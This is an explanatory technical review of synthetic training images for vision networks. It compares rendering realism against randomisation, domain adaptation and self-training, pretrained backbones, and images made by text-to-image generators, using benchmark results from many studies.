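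A complex background can also reduce accuracy. In dim light, the side-view score for the cabin, a small part, was 71.3 with the empty background and 11.3 with the factory background. The detectors might have been less sensitive to the lighting if the training had included the usual random changes to the images, such as changes in brightness.

### Realistic content

Realism also concerns what a scene contains. Eversberg and Lambrecht summarise experiments by Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues. In one, placing objects in a model of the test scene improved mean average precision by up to 16 points over placing them in an unrelated scene, but the model had to be built by hand.

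Meta-Sim, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2019, adjusts the content automatically. The user writes rules that generate rough scenes, for example a road with cars at random positions. A neural network then changes properties of the objects, such as their position and orientation, so that the rendered images become statistically more similar to a collection of real ones. To measure the similarity, a pretrained network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The distance between the two collections is then

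D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

where a and a′ are the features of two rendered images, b and b′ are those of two real images, and k measures how similar two sets of features are. If rendered images are as similar to real ones as the images within each collection are to each other, D is zero. For instance, if the rules scatter cars across the whole road but most real cars keep to their lanes, moving the rendered cars into lanes reduces D.

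This step needs no labels for the real images. If a small labelled set is available, Meta-Sim can also favour changes that make a network trained on the rendered images more accurate on that set. However, it can only adjust what the rules provide, so it can't add a bicycle if the rules never generate one. It also fits the training images to one set of real conditions, which is a disadvantage if the network will later be used in different conditions.

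### Restyling rendered frames

A generative model can alter an image after rendering. The aim is to make the lighting and materials more lifelike while keeping every object in place, so that the original labels still apply.

In *Object Detection using Domain Randomization and Generative Adversarial Refinement of Synthetic Images*, Camaro Nogues, Huie and Dasgupta (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make rendered images more realistic. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, which trains the first to make more convincing images. Training the GAN took only a few hundred unlabelled photographs of industrial electrical parts. A detector trained on both the original renders and the restyled versions reached a mean average precision above 95. That figure alone doesn't show how much the restyling contributed, because the renders were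 already randomised.

Newer systems use video models. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for tracking people, robots and forklifts through buildings with many cameras. It has 282.5 hours of video, nearly all of it rendered in Isaac Sim. The 2026 release adds scenes restyled with Cosmos Transfer 2.5, a generative video model from Nvidia. The model takes the rendered video, an image of the outlines computed from the depth map, and a text prompt describing the desired look. Its output replaces the colour images, while the boxes, depth maps and camera positions stay the same.

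The benchmark also has a hidden test set from two real warehouses. Training the same network with and without the restyled frames and comparing the scores on this set could show whether restyling helps. Wang and colleagues present restyling as a way to improve performance on real images, but they don't report this comparison or give any other evidence that it does. Their published rankings come from 2024 and 2025, before the benchmark included restyled frames or real warehouses.

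They also do not measure whether restyling damages the labels. They state that the new frames remain aligned with the old labels pixel by pixel, and the outlines should help with this, but they describe automatic checks only on the original renders, before restyling. A generative model could still move an edge, remove a distant person or turn one object into another. Suppose it moves a 50-pixel-wide object 5 pixels sideways. The old box and the correct one then overlap in 45 of the 55 columns they cover together, an IoU of 0.82. A detector that finds the object's true position would fail at three of the ten thresholds of mAP@50:95 if scored against the old label. Training on many such labels could teach a detector to draw loose boxes.

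Depth outlines also miss anything flat, such as a floor marking or the print on a carton, so the model has to take those from the rendered video. Cosmos Transfer processes each camera's view separately, so the same person could have a different jacket in two views. This would matter here because the task includes recognising people across cameras. A team could check for such damage by having people label a sample of restyled frames and comparing their labels with the originals.

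*Synthetic Industrial Object Detection* (Araya-Martinez, Sanchis Reig and colleagues, 2025) compared generative restyling with simpler methods. The restyling used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with prompts taken from real scenes. The simpler methods included filters that select rendered images by brightness or by perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. The hash filter gave the best results, with 98 mAP@50 on images from the car industry and logistics, and 67 on a public robotics dataset. Restyling took much longer and showed no apparent gain over the simpler methods when the original renders were already varied enough. It might still help a team whose renders all look alike.

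### Varying the frequency spectrum

PASTA, short for proportional amplitude spectrum training augmentation, adds variety without rendering anything again. It addresses the lack of variation in fine detail that Hofmeijer and colleagues describe in synthetic images. For each training image, a program computes the frequency spectrum and multiplies each amplitude by a random factor:

A′ = ε × A

where ε comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The spread of ε is larger for high frequencies, which carry the fine detail. The program leaves the phases alone and converts the spectrum back into an image.

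For example, if a broad gradient of light has an amplitude of 100, a spread of 0.1 keeps it mostly between 90 and 110. If a fine texture has an amplitude of 4, a spread of 0.5 keeps it mostly between 2 and 6. The gradient barely changes, while the texture can become three times as strong from one image to the next. Objects stay where they were because the phases don't change, so the labels remain usable.

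Hofmeijer and colleagues report that PASTA significantly improves the accuracy of detectors on real images, especially in combination with RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes. They don't give scores. In the similar hand-pose experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit was much larger on one test set than on the other, which suggests that it depends on the test set.

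PASTA makes each synthetic image less realistic, but it also makes fine detail vary more from image to image, as it does among real photographs. The collection as a whole therefore becomes more realistic in one respect, so adding variety does not always reduce realism.

### Testing variety against realism

Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude from several studies that adding variation often improves results on real images more than adding visual realism does. They cite studies by Tremblay and colleagues and by Araya-Martinez and colleagues in support, but neither is a clean test of this conclusion.

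Tremblay and colleagues trained three detectors on their randomised cars and on Virtual KITTI, which imitates the streets in the test photographs. The average precision on KITTI was:

| Detector | Randomised images | Virtual KITTI | Advantage of randomised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | 6.9 |
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | 10.2 |

Training on random images gave higher accuracy with the two weaker detectors and slightly lower accuracy with the best one. When the team pretrained the best detector on COCO, it also did better with random images, by 83.7 to 79.7. But there were 100,000 random images and only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI. Accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 random images, so some or all of their advantage may come from their greater number. The team argues that the comparison is fair because extra random images cost almost nothing.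 That is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show which kind of image trains a network better. Virtual KITTI was made with a game engine, so the result is only weak evidence about images made with modern ray tracing.

The study by Araya-Martinez and colleagues shows only that generative restyling wasn't worth the time when the renders were already varied. The methods that beat it were filters, which remove images and can't make a collection more varied, so their success is not evidence that adding variety works better than adding realism.

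Eversberg and Lambrecht tested the question more directly, by changing one aspect of the images at a time. They trained a detector on 5,000 renders of a turbine blade and tested it on 650 photographs from a workshop:

| Aspect | Version | mAP@50:95 | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Random white lamps | 63.1 | 92.8 |
| Lighting | Panoramic photographs of real rooms | 64.2 | 93.1 |
| Background | Random photographs from COCO | 64.2 | 93.1 |
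| Background | 43 photographs of the workstation | 61.2 | 93.8 |
| Surface of the blade | Random photographs from COCO | 62.3 | 94.6 |
| Surface of the blade | Random materials | 64.4 | 96.2 |
| Surface of the blade | Realistic materials | 65.3 | 96.3 |
| Surface of the blade | Photographs of the real blade's surface | 64.8 | 94.8 |

They conclude that a team should make the object and its lighting realistic but vary everything else. Plain cubes with random textures worked slightly better than realistic tools as the objects placed around the blade.

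Most of the differences are small, however, and the experiments used a single random seed, so a gap of about a point could be chance. The result for backgrounds also depends on the metric, since the workstation photographs gave a higher mAP@50. There were only 43 of these photographs, compared with more than 118,000 COCO images, so the realistic set was far less varied. A few thousand photographs of workshops might have given better results than either set.

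Realism and variety can work together. The best version of the blade's surface used 55 different materials that resembled the real one, and it did slightly better than the version that used 20 close-up photographs of the blade itself.

The choice also depends on how much realism a team can afford. Eversberg and Lambrecht describe a study in which a pose network couldn't learn its task from images of objects dropped onto a simple black box with simulated gravity. Rendering the objects on random photographs without physics worked much better. But Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues found that training with objects in detailed rooms beat training with objects rendered on photographs by up to 24 points. Scenes with correct physics but bare surroundings may thus be worse than objects on random photographs, because they are neither realistic nor varied.

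Within a detailed scene, finer rendering doesn't always improve accuracy. Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues found that their high-quality setting added 6 points on one test set but nothing on another with simpler materials and lighting. Realism matters more for reflective or transparent materials. Besides the metal parts, Eversberg and Lambrecht mention a study of drinking glasses in which backgrounds similar to those in the test images gave substantially better results than random ones. The camera sees the background through the glass, so the background affects how the object looks.

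Variety has the clearest advantage when a team doesn't know where the network will be used or can't model the conditions accurately, as with the card-playing robot's fisheye lenses. For a fixed camera in a known factory, narrower ranges of variation and realistic materials are a better starting point. Rendering simple scenes is now fast enough that teams rarely have to choose between the two. Zhu and colleagues ray-traced their randomised parts in 1 to 3 seconds per image, so a training set of 8,000 images takes between two and seven hours.

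## Can unlabelled real images and pretrained networks narrow the gap?

Some methods change the training rather than the synthetic images. Unsupervised domain adaptation also trains the network on unlabelled photographs from the setting where it will be used. A camera on a car can collect thousands of these in a day, and nobody has to draw masks on them. Another approach needs no photographs from that setting because it starts with a backbone pretrained on a very large collection of real images.

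### Adversarial alignment

A network first turns an image into features and then predicts the label from them. If real images produced the same range of features as synthetic ones, a predictor trained on synthetic images should also work on real ones. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes DANN, a method that trains the network to produce similar features for both. It adds a second classifier that predicts from the features whether an image is synthetic or real. The network learns to produce features that are useful for predicting the label but not for telling synthetic images from real ones.

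The objective is

E = L − μ(Dₛ + Dₜ)

L is the average label loss on the synthetic images. Dₛ and Dₜ are the origin classifier's average losses on synthetic and real images, and μ sets the balance between the two aims. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to lower E, and the origin classifier to raise it. The real images need no labels because they appear only in Dₜ, which can be calculated from the fact that they are real.

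The origin classifier's loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct origin. If p is 0.9 for every image, Dₛ and Dₜ are both 0.105. If the features contain no information about the origin, p is 0.5 and both losses are 0.693. With μ = 0.1, hiding the origin therefore lowers E by 0.1 × 2 × (0.693 − 0.105), or 0.118. Hiding the origin is worthwhile as long as it raises the label loss by less than 0.118.

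*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to train all the parts together. Normally, the origin classifier's gradient would flow back into the feature extractor and make the origin easier to recognise. A gradient reversal layer multiplies this gradient by −μ on the way, so the features change to make the origin harder to recognise.

The method aims to reduce the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but a low error on real images also requires a classifier that does well on both real and rendered images. Suppose half of the rendered vehicles are trucks, but only 20% of the real ones are. If the features match perfectly and the predictor makes no errors on rendered vehicles, it will label half of the real vehicles as trucks, so it will mislabel at least 30% of all real vehicles. Even if the shares were equal, the features of real trucks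 could match those of rendered cars, and the origin classifier would not detect the swap.

In *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of aligning all features at once. Their method averages the features of each class into a prototype, then pulls each pixel's features towards the prototype of its class and pushes the classes apart. For real images it has to use the network's own predictions as labels, so it leaves out the most uncertain pixels.

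Alignment is even harder in object detection. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which DANN brought detectors only limited gains, because most of an image is background. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers 0.2% of a frame from Grand Theft Auto V, so matching the features of whole frames mostly aligns roads, buildings and sky. Later methods also align the features of regions the detector marks as possible objects. This may still not be enough, because the same features can correspond to a different class or box in real images than in synthetic ones.

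### Self-training

In self-training, a network labels real images and then learns from its own labels. Most current methods use two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, and repeat these steps for each batch:

1. The student trains on synthetic images with their exact labels.
2. The teacher predicts class probabilities for every pixel of an unlabelled photograph. The most probable class becomes the pixel's pseudo-label.
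3. The program calculates q, the share of pixels for which the highest probability exceeds a threshold.
4. The student trains on an altered version of the photograph with the pseudo-labels, and the program multiplies the loss by q.
5. The teacher's weights T move slightly towards the student's weights S.

The last step is a running average:

T ← αT + (1 − α)S

In *TC-ADA*, Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026) set α to at most 0.999 and the threshold to 0.968. With α = 0.999, the teacher's old weights still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 updates, so a few bad batches hardly affect the pseudo-labels. If 70% of a photograph's pixels pass the threshold, its loss gets 0.7 times the weight it would get if all of them passed.

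The alterations in step 4 keep the student from simply copying the teacher. One common method cuts the pixels of some classes out of a synthetic image and pastes them, with their labels, onto the photograph. Another, masked image consistency (MIC), hides patches of the photograph. The student must still match the labels the teacher produced from the whole photograph, so it has to use the surroundings to label the hidden patches.

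The main danger is confirmation bias, in which errors reinforce themselves. Suppose the teacher labels pale pavement as road. The student learns the error, and averaging the student's weights into the teacher's passes it back with a higher probability, so more pavement pixels pass the threshold. Confidence is a poor safeguard because a network trained on synthetic images can be confidently wrong about things absent from those images.

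Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, measured how much the design matters. They trained a network on the game frames of Richter and colleagues and tested it on Cityscapes. Without any adaptation, it reached a mean IoU of 71.8. Labelling the photographs once with that network and training a new one on the result gave 73.6. A modern method with a running-average teacher gave 79.8. (It also used masking and a penalty for forgetting the pretraining, so the teacher doesn't account for the whole difference.)

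Self-training can reinforce a network's own errors even when the backbone is strong. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) studies panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class. Its networks trained on SYNTHIA, a set of rendered street scenes. Basic self-training raised the score on Cityscapes by 3.7 points but barely raised it on Vistas, a more varied collection of street photographs. The paper attributes this to errors that reinforced themselves. When combined with another correction, filtering the pseudo-labels by confidence added a further 4.0 points on Cityscapes and 1.4 on Vistas.

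Strict filtering limits the student's training to pixels that were already easy for the teacher. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the labels to harder pixels with SAM, the model that outlines objects. If all the confidently labelled pixels inside one of SAM's outlines have the same class, the whole outline receives that class. If their classes differ, the original pseudo-labels stay. The method also uses class prototypes from another pretrained network, DINOv3. These prototypes are fixed, so the teacher's errors can't distort them. Together, the two additions raised mean IoU on Cityscapes by 1.3 points over a strong baseline.

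Rare classes need separate treatment. A teacher that seldom predicts "train" produces few pseudo-labels for trains, so the student sees few examples. DAFormer, a self-training method from 2022, therefore more often picks synthetic images that contain rare classes. This works because the synthetic labels are certain.

### Pretrained backbones

Large pretrained backbones have been trained on so many real images that their features depend less on whether an image is a photograph or a render. DINOv2, a widely used one, was trained without labels on LVD-142M, a collection of about 142 million images. A team can freeze such a backbone and train only the decoder, which turns features into a mask. The team can also tune all the weights, or add a small trainable module and freeze the rest.

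Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, compared these options. Their module sits between the layers of a frozen backbone and adds a correction to the features that pass through. For the large version of DINOv2, it has 3 million adjustable values, compared with 304 million in the backbone. They trained on the game frames alone, and these are the mean IoU scores on Cityscapes:

| Backbone | All weights tuned | Frozen | Frozen, with small module |
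|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 56.3 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| EVA02, large | 66.3 | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| DINOv2, large | 65.7 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 64.6 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Radio, giant | 69.3 | 66.3 | 71.9 |

The small module gave the best result with every backbone. Tuning all the weights gave the lowest training loss on the game frames, but scored lower than the module on photographs. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fully tuned network overfits to the game and loses some of what it learned in pretraining. Freezing the backbone prevents this, but it beat full tuning only for DINOv2. The other three backbones apparently needed some adjustment to the task.

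Full tuning can work better than this table suggests. Englert and colleagues tuned all the weights of the large DINOv2 and reached 71.8, slightly more than Wei and colleagues reached with their module. They used a different decoder and changed the early layers more slowly than the late ones, so training settings may matter as much as whether the weights are frozen or tuned. Freezing is still common. For example, *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines CLIP and DINOv2 and freezes both.

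Other remedies also help less when the backbone is good. When Wei and colleagues added PASTA, which varies the frequency spectrum of the training images, DINOv2's score rose by 1.5 points with full tuning but by only 0.2 with the backbone frozen.

Self-training and pretrained backbones can also interfere with each other. Many self-training methods include a penalty that keeps the student's features close to those from pretraining. Englert and Dubbelman (2025) report in *VFM-UDA++* that the usual form of this penalty lowers accuracy with large pretrained backbones, so they had to adapt it.

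Pretraining helps less when the new images differ from those the network first learned from. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that networks trained on images and text have learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs, so their features may work poorly on thermal images. Large backbones can also be too slow for a car or robot. One remedy is to train a small network on real images labelled by the large one. In tests by Yan and colleagues with all the real labels of Cityscapes, PIDNet-S, a small network fast enough for live video, scored 75.6, compared with 83.9 for a network with a large DINOv3 backbone. The limit on size therefore lowered the score by about 8 points even without any synthetic-to-real gap.

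### From game frames to Cityscapes

Progress is easiest to follow on one benchmark, in which networks train on the labelled game frames and are tested on the 500 Cityscapes validation photographs. Methods that use unlabelled photographs also train on the Cityscapes training set, without its masks. The table gives mean IoU over 19 classes. The scores for early networks come from Fan and colleagues, and those for DAFormer, HRDA and MIC from Wei and colleagues.

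| Network or method | Game frames only | With unlabelled photographs | All real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early convolutional networks | 37.1 | 42.4 to 46.5 | Not given |
| DAFormer (2022) | 52.3 | 68.3 | Not given |
| HRDA (2022) | 57.4 | 73.8 | Not given |
| MIC (2023) | Not given | 75.9 | Not given |
| Wei and colleagues, Radio backbone (2025) | 71.9 | 78.2 | Not given |
| Englert and colleagues, large DINOv2 (2025) | 71.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
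| Yan and colleagues, base-size DINOv3 (2026) | 69.8 | 77.1 | 82.5 |

Published tables sometimes give different scores for the same method. AdaptSeg, an adversarial method from 2018, scores 42.4 in the table by Fan and colleagues and 47.8 in the one by Wei and colleagues, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. Researchers have also compared methods on the same 500 photographs for years, which may have favoured settings that suit those images.

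The rise over time is much too large to be explained this way. A network trained on game frames alone now scores higher than DAFormer did with unlabelled photographs. Much of the improvement came from the backbone. DACS, a self-training method from 2021, reached 58.2 with an older backbone and 77.1 when Yan and colleagues used it with DINOv3 and a newer decoder.

Each of the last two rows compares one network under all three conditions, so they allow a fair measurement of the shortfall. Without photographs from Cityscapes, the networks scored 13.2 and 12.7 points lower than with full supervision on real images. Unlabelled photographs reduced the shortfall to 5.2 and 5.4 points, recovering about three-fifths of the loss in both studies. Englert and colleagues reached 80.3 by adding unlabelled photographs from four other driving collections, the highest score in these studies for a network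 whose only labels came from the game. More photographs from Cityscapes itself didn't help (79.5).

Englert and colleagues also tested whether adapting a network to one city or camera makes it worse elsewhere. For this they used WildDash2, which was not part of the training data and contains photographs from many places and conditions. Adapting the network to Cityscapes raised its WildDash2 score from 65.5 to 69.0.

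Self-training can raise a network's mean IoU while leaving errors on some classes in place. Before adaptation, the DINOv2 network of Wei and colleagues had an IoU of about 62 for pavements. After adaptation, their two DINOv2 networks scored 63.4 and 57.8, although their mean IoU had risen to about 77. MIC, with an older backbone and a lower mean, reached 80.1 on pavements. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but Wei and colleagues didn't test for the cause. A carmaker would need to check the score for each class, since confusing pavement with road is a serious error for a car.

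Better synthetic images can improve accuracy about as much as unlabelled photographs. When Englert and colleagues added two other rendered collections, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn, to the game frames, the network scored 79.7 without any adaptation, almost the same as with game frames and unlabelled photographs. Adaptation raised the score by only 1.8 points, to 81.5. Englert and colleagues doubt that such small gains justify the more complicated training.

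However, the result depends on picking the right collection. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes, another rendered set, lowered the score without adaptation to 75.9, while the adapted network still reached 80.8. A team without labelled photographs can't easily tell which synthetic collection suits its setting, so adaptation is useful for limiting the harm from a poor choice.

### Does a pretrained backbone count as synthetic-only training?

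The DINOv2 networks trained on game images are synthetic-only in the usual sense, since nobody labelled real images for the task. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (2023), the predecessor of *Rein++*, stresses that its networks were not fine-tuned on real street scenes and reports that they did surprisingly well even at night. But their backbones had learned from a vast number of real images, probably including night scenes.

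Networks trained on synthetic images have long used real ones for pretraining. DAFormer and MIC start from backbones pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs people sorted into classes by hand. DINOv2 was pretrained without those labels, so in one sense it relies less on human labelling than the older backbones, but it relies on far more real images.

The pretraining accounts for a good part of the accuracy. *MC-PanDA++* compared two networks trained only on SYNTHIA, one with a backbone pretrained on labelled images and one with DINOv2. The DINOv2 network scored 5.2 points higher on Cityscapes and 8.5 points higher on Vistas. Both networks used the same synthetic images, so the images don't explain these gains.

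A company that wants to avoid drawing masks can download a public backbone, and it would probably use the same one if it trained on real labels. The pretraining then adds no cost, and "synthetic-only" correctly describes the company's labelling costs. But these results are not evidence that synthetic images can replace real ones altogether. Such evidence would have to come from a network trained from scratch, like those of Wachter and colleagues, or one whose backbone had also learned only from synthetic images.

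The backbone's pretraining images may also include photographs much like the test images. If so, the network has in effect already trained on unlabelled images from the target setting, and its score is weaker evidence of how it would perform in a setting that is new to the backbone. The results on Cityscapes may therefore not carry over to a factory with unusual parts or a hospital with its own type of scanner, and either would need to test the network on its own images.

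## Can text-to-image models supply the training images?

A text-to-image model can produce a picture from a single sentence because it has already learned from captioned images what the things described look like. A team can therefore produce pictures of a lifeboat or a fire salamander without the 3D models a renderer would need. Like a pretrained backbone, though, the generator has learned from a vast number of real images.

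### From prompt to labelled image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new image from a prompt, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes part of it, over perhaps 20 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open family of models, works on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder then expands into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt.

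When the class name in the prompt serves as the label, the label may not match the image, for example because the name has two meanings. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, and a generator given only the word "crane" could draw either. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, give this ambiguity as one reason why their short prompts produced very poor training images.

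Generated images can also get details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Geng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often drew it with the wrong engines or wheels. They filtered their images with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and kept the 30% with the highest scores in each class. This removes a "dog" image that contains no dog, but it probably leaves in many images of aircraft with an extra engine.

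### Guidance

A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once without the prompt (n₀) and once with it (n₁). The program then uses

n = n₀ + w(n₁ − n₀)

where w is the guidance scale. With w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. If n₀ is 0.2 and n₁ is 0.3 at some point in the image, a scale of 2 gives 0.4, and 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, gives 0.95. Strong guidance makes the object easier to recognise, but it also makes the images more alike.

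Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured both effects. For recognisability, they had a strong ImageNet classifier label 50 generated images per class and combined its precision and recall into one score. For diversity, they calculated how widely the features of the images in a class were spread. They then trained a new classifier on 1.3 million generated images, about as many as ImageNet has for training, and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. These are results for Stable Diffusion, with the first two scores measured on images made from class names:

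| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy with class names (%) | Accuracy with captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 48.1 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 41.6 | 51.1 |
| 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 26.1 | 33.6 |

With class names as prompts, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 7.5 made the images much more recognisable but lowered accuracy by 17 points. Diversity alone isn't enough either. When a language model wrote a sentence around each class name, such as "a tench with fish in the distance", the images were more diverse than those from any other prompt type at a scale of 2, but recognisability fell to 0.32 and accuracy was only 38.4%.

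The captions worked best, because varied text leads to varied images. But they describe ImageNet's own training photographs, which a team trying to do without photographs wouldn't have. Without such captions, the best result for Stable Diffusion was 50.2%, using seven sentence templates like "a photo of the large tench".

### Boxes and masks

A class name doesn't say where the object is. One way to get boxes or masks is layout conditioning, in which the generator receives a plan of the image along with the prompt. The plan might be a set of named boxes or a rough mask, and it becomes the label. It is wrong wherever the generator departs from it, for example by drawing a dog that sticks out of its box or adding a second dog that the plan doesn't mention. (Restyling a rendered frame carries the same risk.)

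A label decoder is a small network that converts the generator's internal features into a mask while the image is being generated. The mask can match the actual image, including objects that nobody planned. But people first have to label some generated images to train the decoder, and if they label only a few, it can repeat their labelling mistakes or fail on shapes missing from those images.

The third option is to have a second model label the finished image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM 3 for this because some of their generators don't accept a layout. The training labels therefore contain SAM 3's errors. The team also labelled the real test images with SAM 3, so copying those errors doesn't lower a network's score. If SAM 3 can label the generated images, it can probably label photographs of the same objects, so generating images saves only the work of taking or finding photographs.

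### Adding more images

Generated images are cheap enough to make by the million, so their value depends on how much each additional million helps. Fan and colleagues tried 54 combinations of generator, guidance scale and prompt type, using Stable Diffusion and two Google models, Imagen and Muse. They then varied the number of training images for selected combinations. From 0.125 to 4 million images, the classifier's loss on real photographs followed a power law:

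L(D) = L(1.3) × (1.3/D)ᵏ

D is the number of training images in millions, L(1.3) is the loss at 1.3 million, and k measures how quickly the loss falls. If k is 0.3, doubling the number of images multiplies the loss by 0.81. If k is 0.1, it multiplies the loss by 0.93, so the same improvement takes about three doublings.

On ImageNet's validation photographs, k was smaller for every generated dataset than for real photographs, and with default prompts and guidance the curve was nearly flat. The results on ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, show what this means in practice. The generated images here come from Stable Diffusion with captions and a guidance scale of 2:

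| Training images | Accuracy with real images (%) | Accuracy with generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| 250,000 | 45.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 36.7 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 45.3 |
| 4 million | Not available | 52.7 |
| 64 million | Not available | 55.0 |

Training on one million generated images worked as well as training on 250,000 photographs, a ratio of four to one. But 64 million generated images didn't quite match 500,000 photographs, so matching them would take more than 128 generated images per photograph. A team that extrapolated from a small trial would therefore badly underestimate how many generated images it needed. The gains slowed beyond 4 million images, and Fan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the classifier was too small for so many. A larger classifier kept improving at roughly the earlier rate up to about 8 million.

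They attribute the smaller k mainly to concepts that the generators can't draw, since adding more pictures of the wrong thing doesn't help. In classes where the generated images were easy to recognise, accuracy improved faster as data was added, and in a few of these it improved faster than with photographs.

One of the two main exceptions to the advantage of real images was test images that differ a lot from ImageNet's photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, a classifier trained on a million generated images scored 52.9%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on a million photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the scores were 33.5% and 29.4%. The prompts for these generated images came from 80 templates, some of which specify a sketch, a painting or a toy. When the prompts were captions of photographs instead, the classifier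 trained on generated images did worse than the one trained on photographs on both sets, scoring 35.7% and 19.5%. The generated images' advantage on these sets therefore seems to come from prompts that specified similar kinds of picture.

The other exception is CLIP, which learns from captions instead of class labels. Its k was only slightly smaller for generated images than for real ones. But CLIP was still much less accurate when trained on generated images, averaging 48.8% across 15 test collections with 371 million of them, compared with 65.7% with as many real images.

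### Fitting the generator to the task

A generator that draws some classes badly should improve with more training on those classes. Azizi and colleagues trained Imagen further on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, then generated 1.2 million images with very little guidance. They used these images to train a ResNet-50, a standard classifier. It classified 69.2% of real photographs correctly, compared with 73.1% when trained on real ones. Training on images from the best earlier generator in their comparison gave 63.0%.

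This is the strongest result for generated images in ImageNet classification among these studies, but the 4-point shortfall probably understates the usual loss. In eleven further comparisons, mostly with stronger classifiers, the shortfall was between 6 and 8 points. The method also needs the whole labelled dataset to adapt the generator, so it saves no labelling. Its practical use is to enlarge a real training set. Adding the generated images to the photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.1%, but adding many more lowered it.

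A team with few labelled images can try the same idea on a smaller scale. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports better detection of rare classes in medical images with a generator adapted to a few real examples. Besides fine-tuning the generator, *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) lists two common approaches, writing better prompts and giving the generator real images as a starting point.

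### Newer generators

As mentioned earlier, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that the better-looking images from newer generators tend to be worse for training. They chose 200 ImageNet classes and had each of thirteen generators produce 500 images per class from the class name alone. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set and tested it on real photographs, and also on new images from the same generator. All figures are accuracy in percent:

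| Source of training images | Year | Real photographs | New images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
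| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest generator gave the best classifier and the newest the worst. The decline wasn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both of the full models from 2023. Boxes and masks showed the same trend across the five generators tested. Mean IoU was 75.2 with photographs, 49.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6 with Qwen-Image.

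The last column of the table suggests the cause. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classified 98% of new pictures from Qwen-Image, so it had learned its task well, but the task was too easy. Newer models follow prompts closely, and when given only a class name, they tend to produce a clear, centred object against a plain or blurred background. Generators that scored higher at following prompts produced worse training images. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated images fairly easily, which confirms that most show the right object. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* describes a similar pattern in trauma images.

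Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured the lack of variety with two scores, using CLIP's features to judge how close images are to each other. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image among their near neighbours. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. If 1,000 generated images all resemble the same 10 of 100 real images, density is high but coverage is only 10%. Many of the generators whose images produced poor classifiers had high density and low coverage. A few, such as SDXL and Sana, scored low on both, which means their images no longer resembled real photographs closely.

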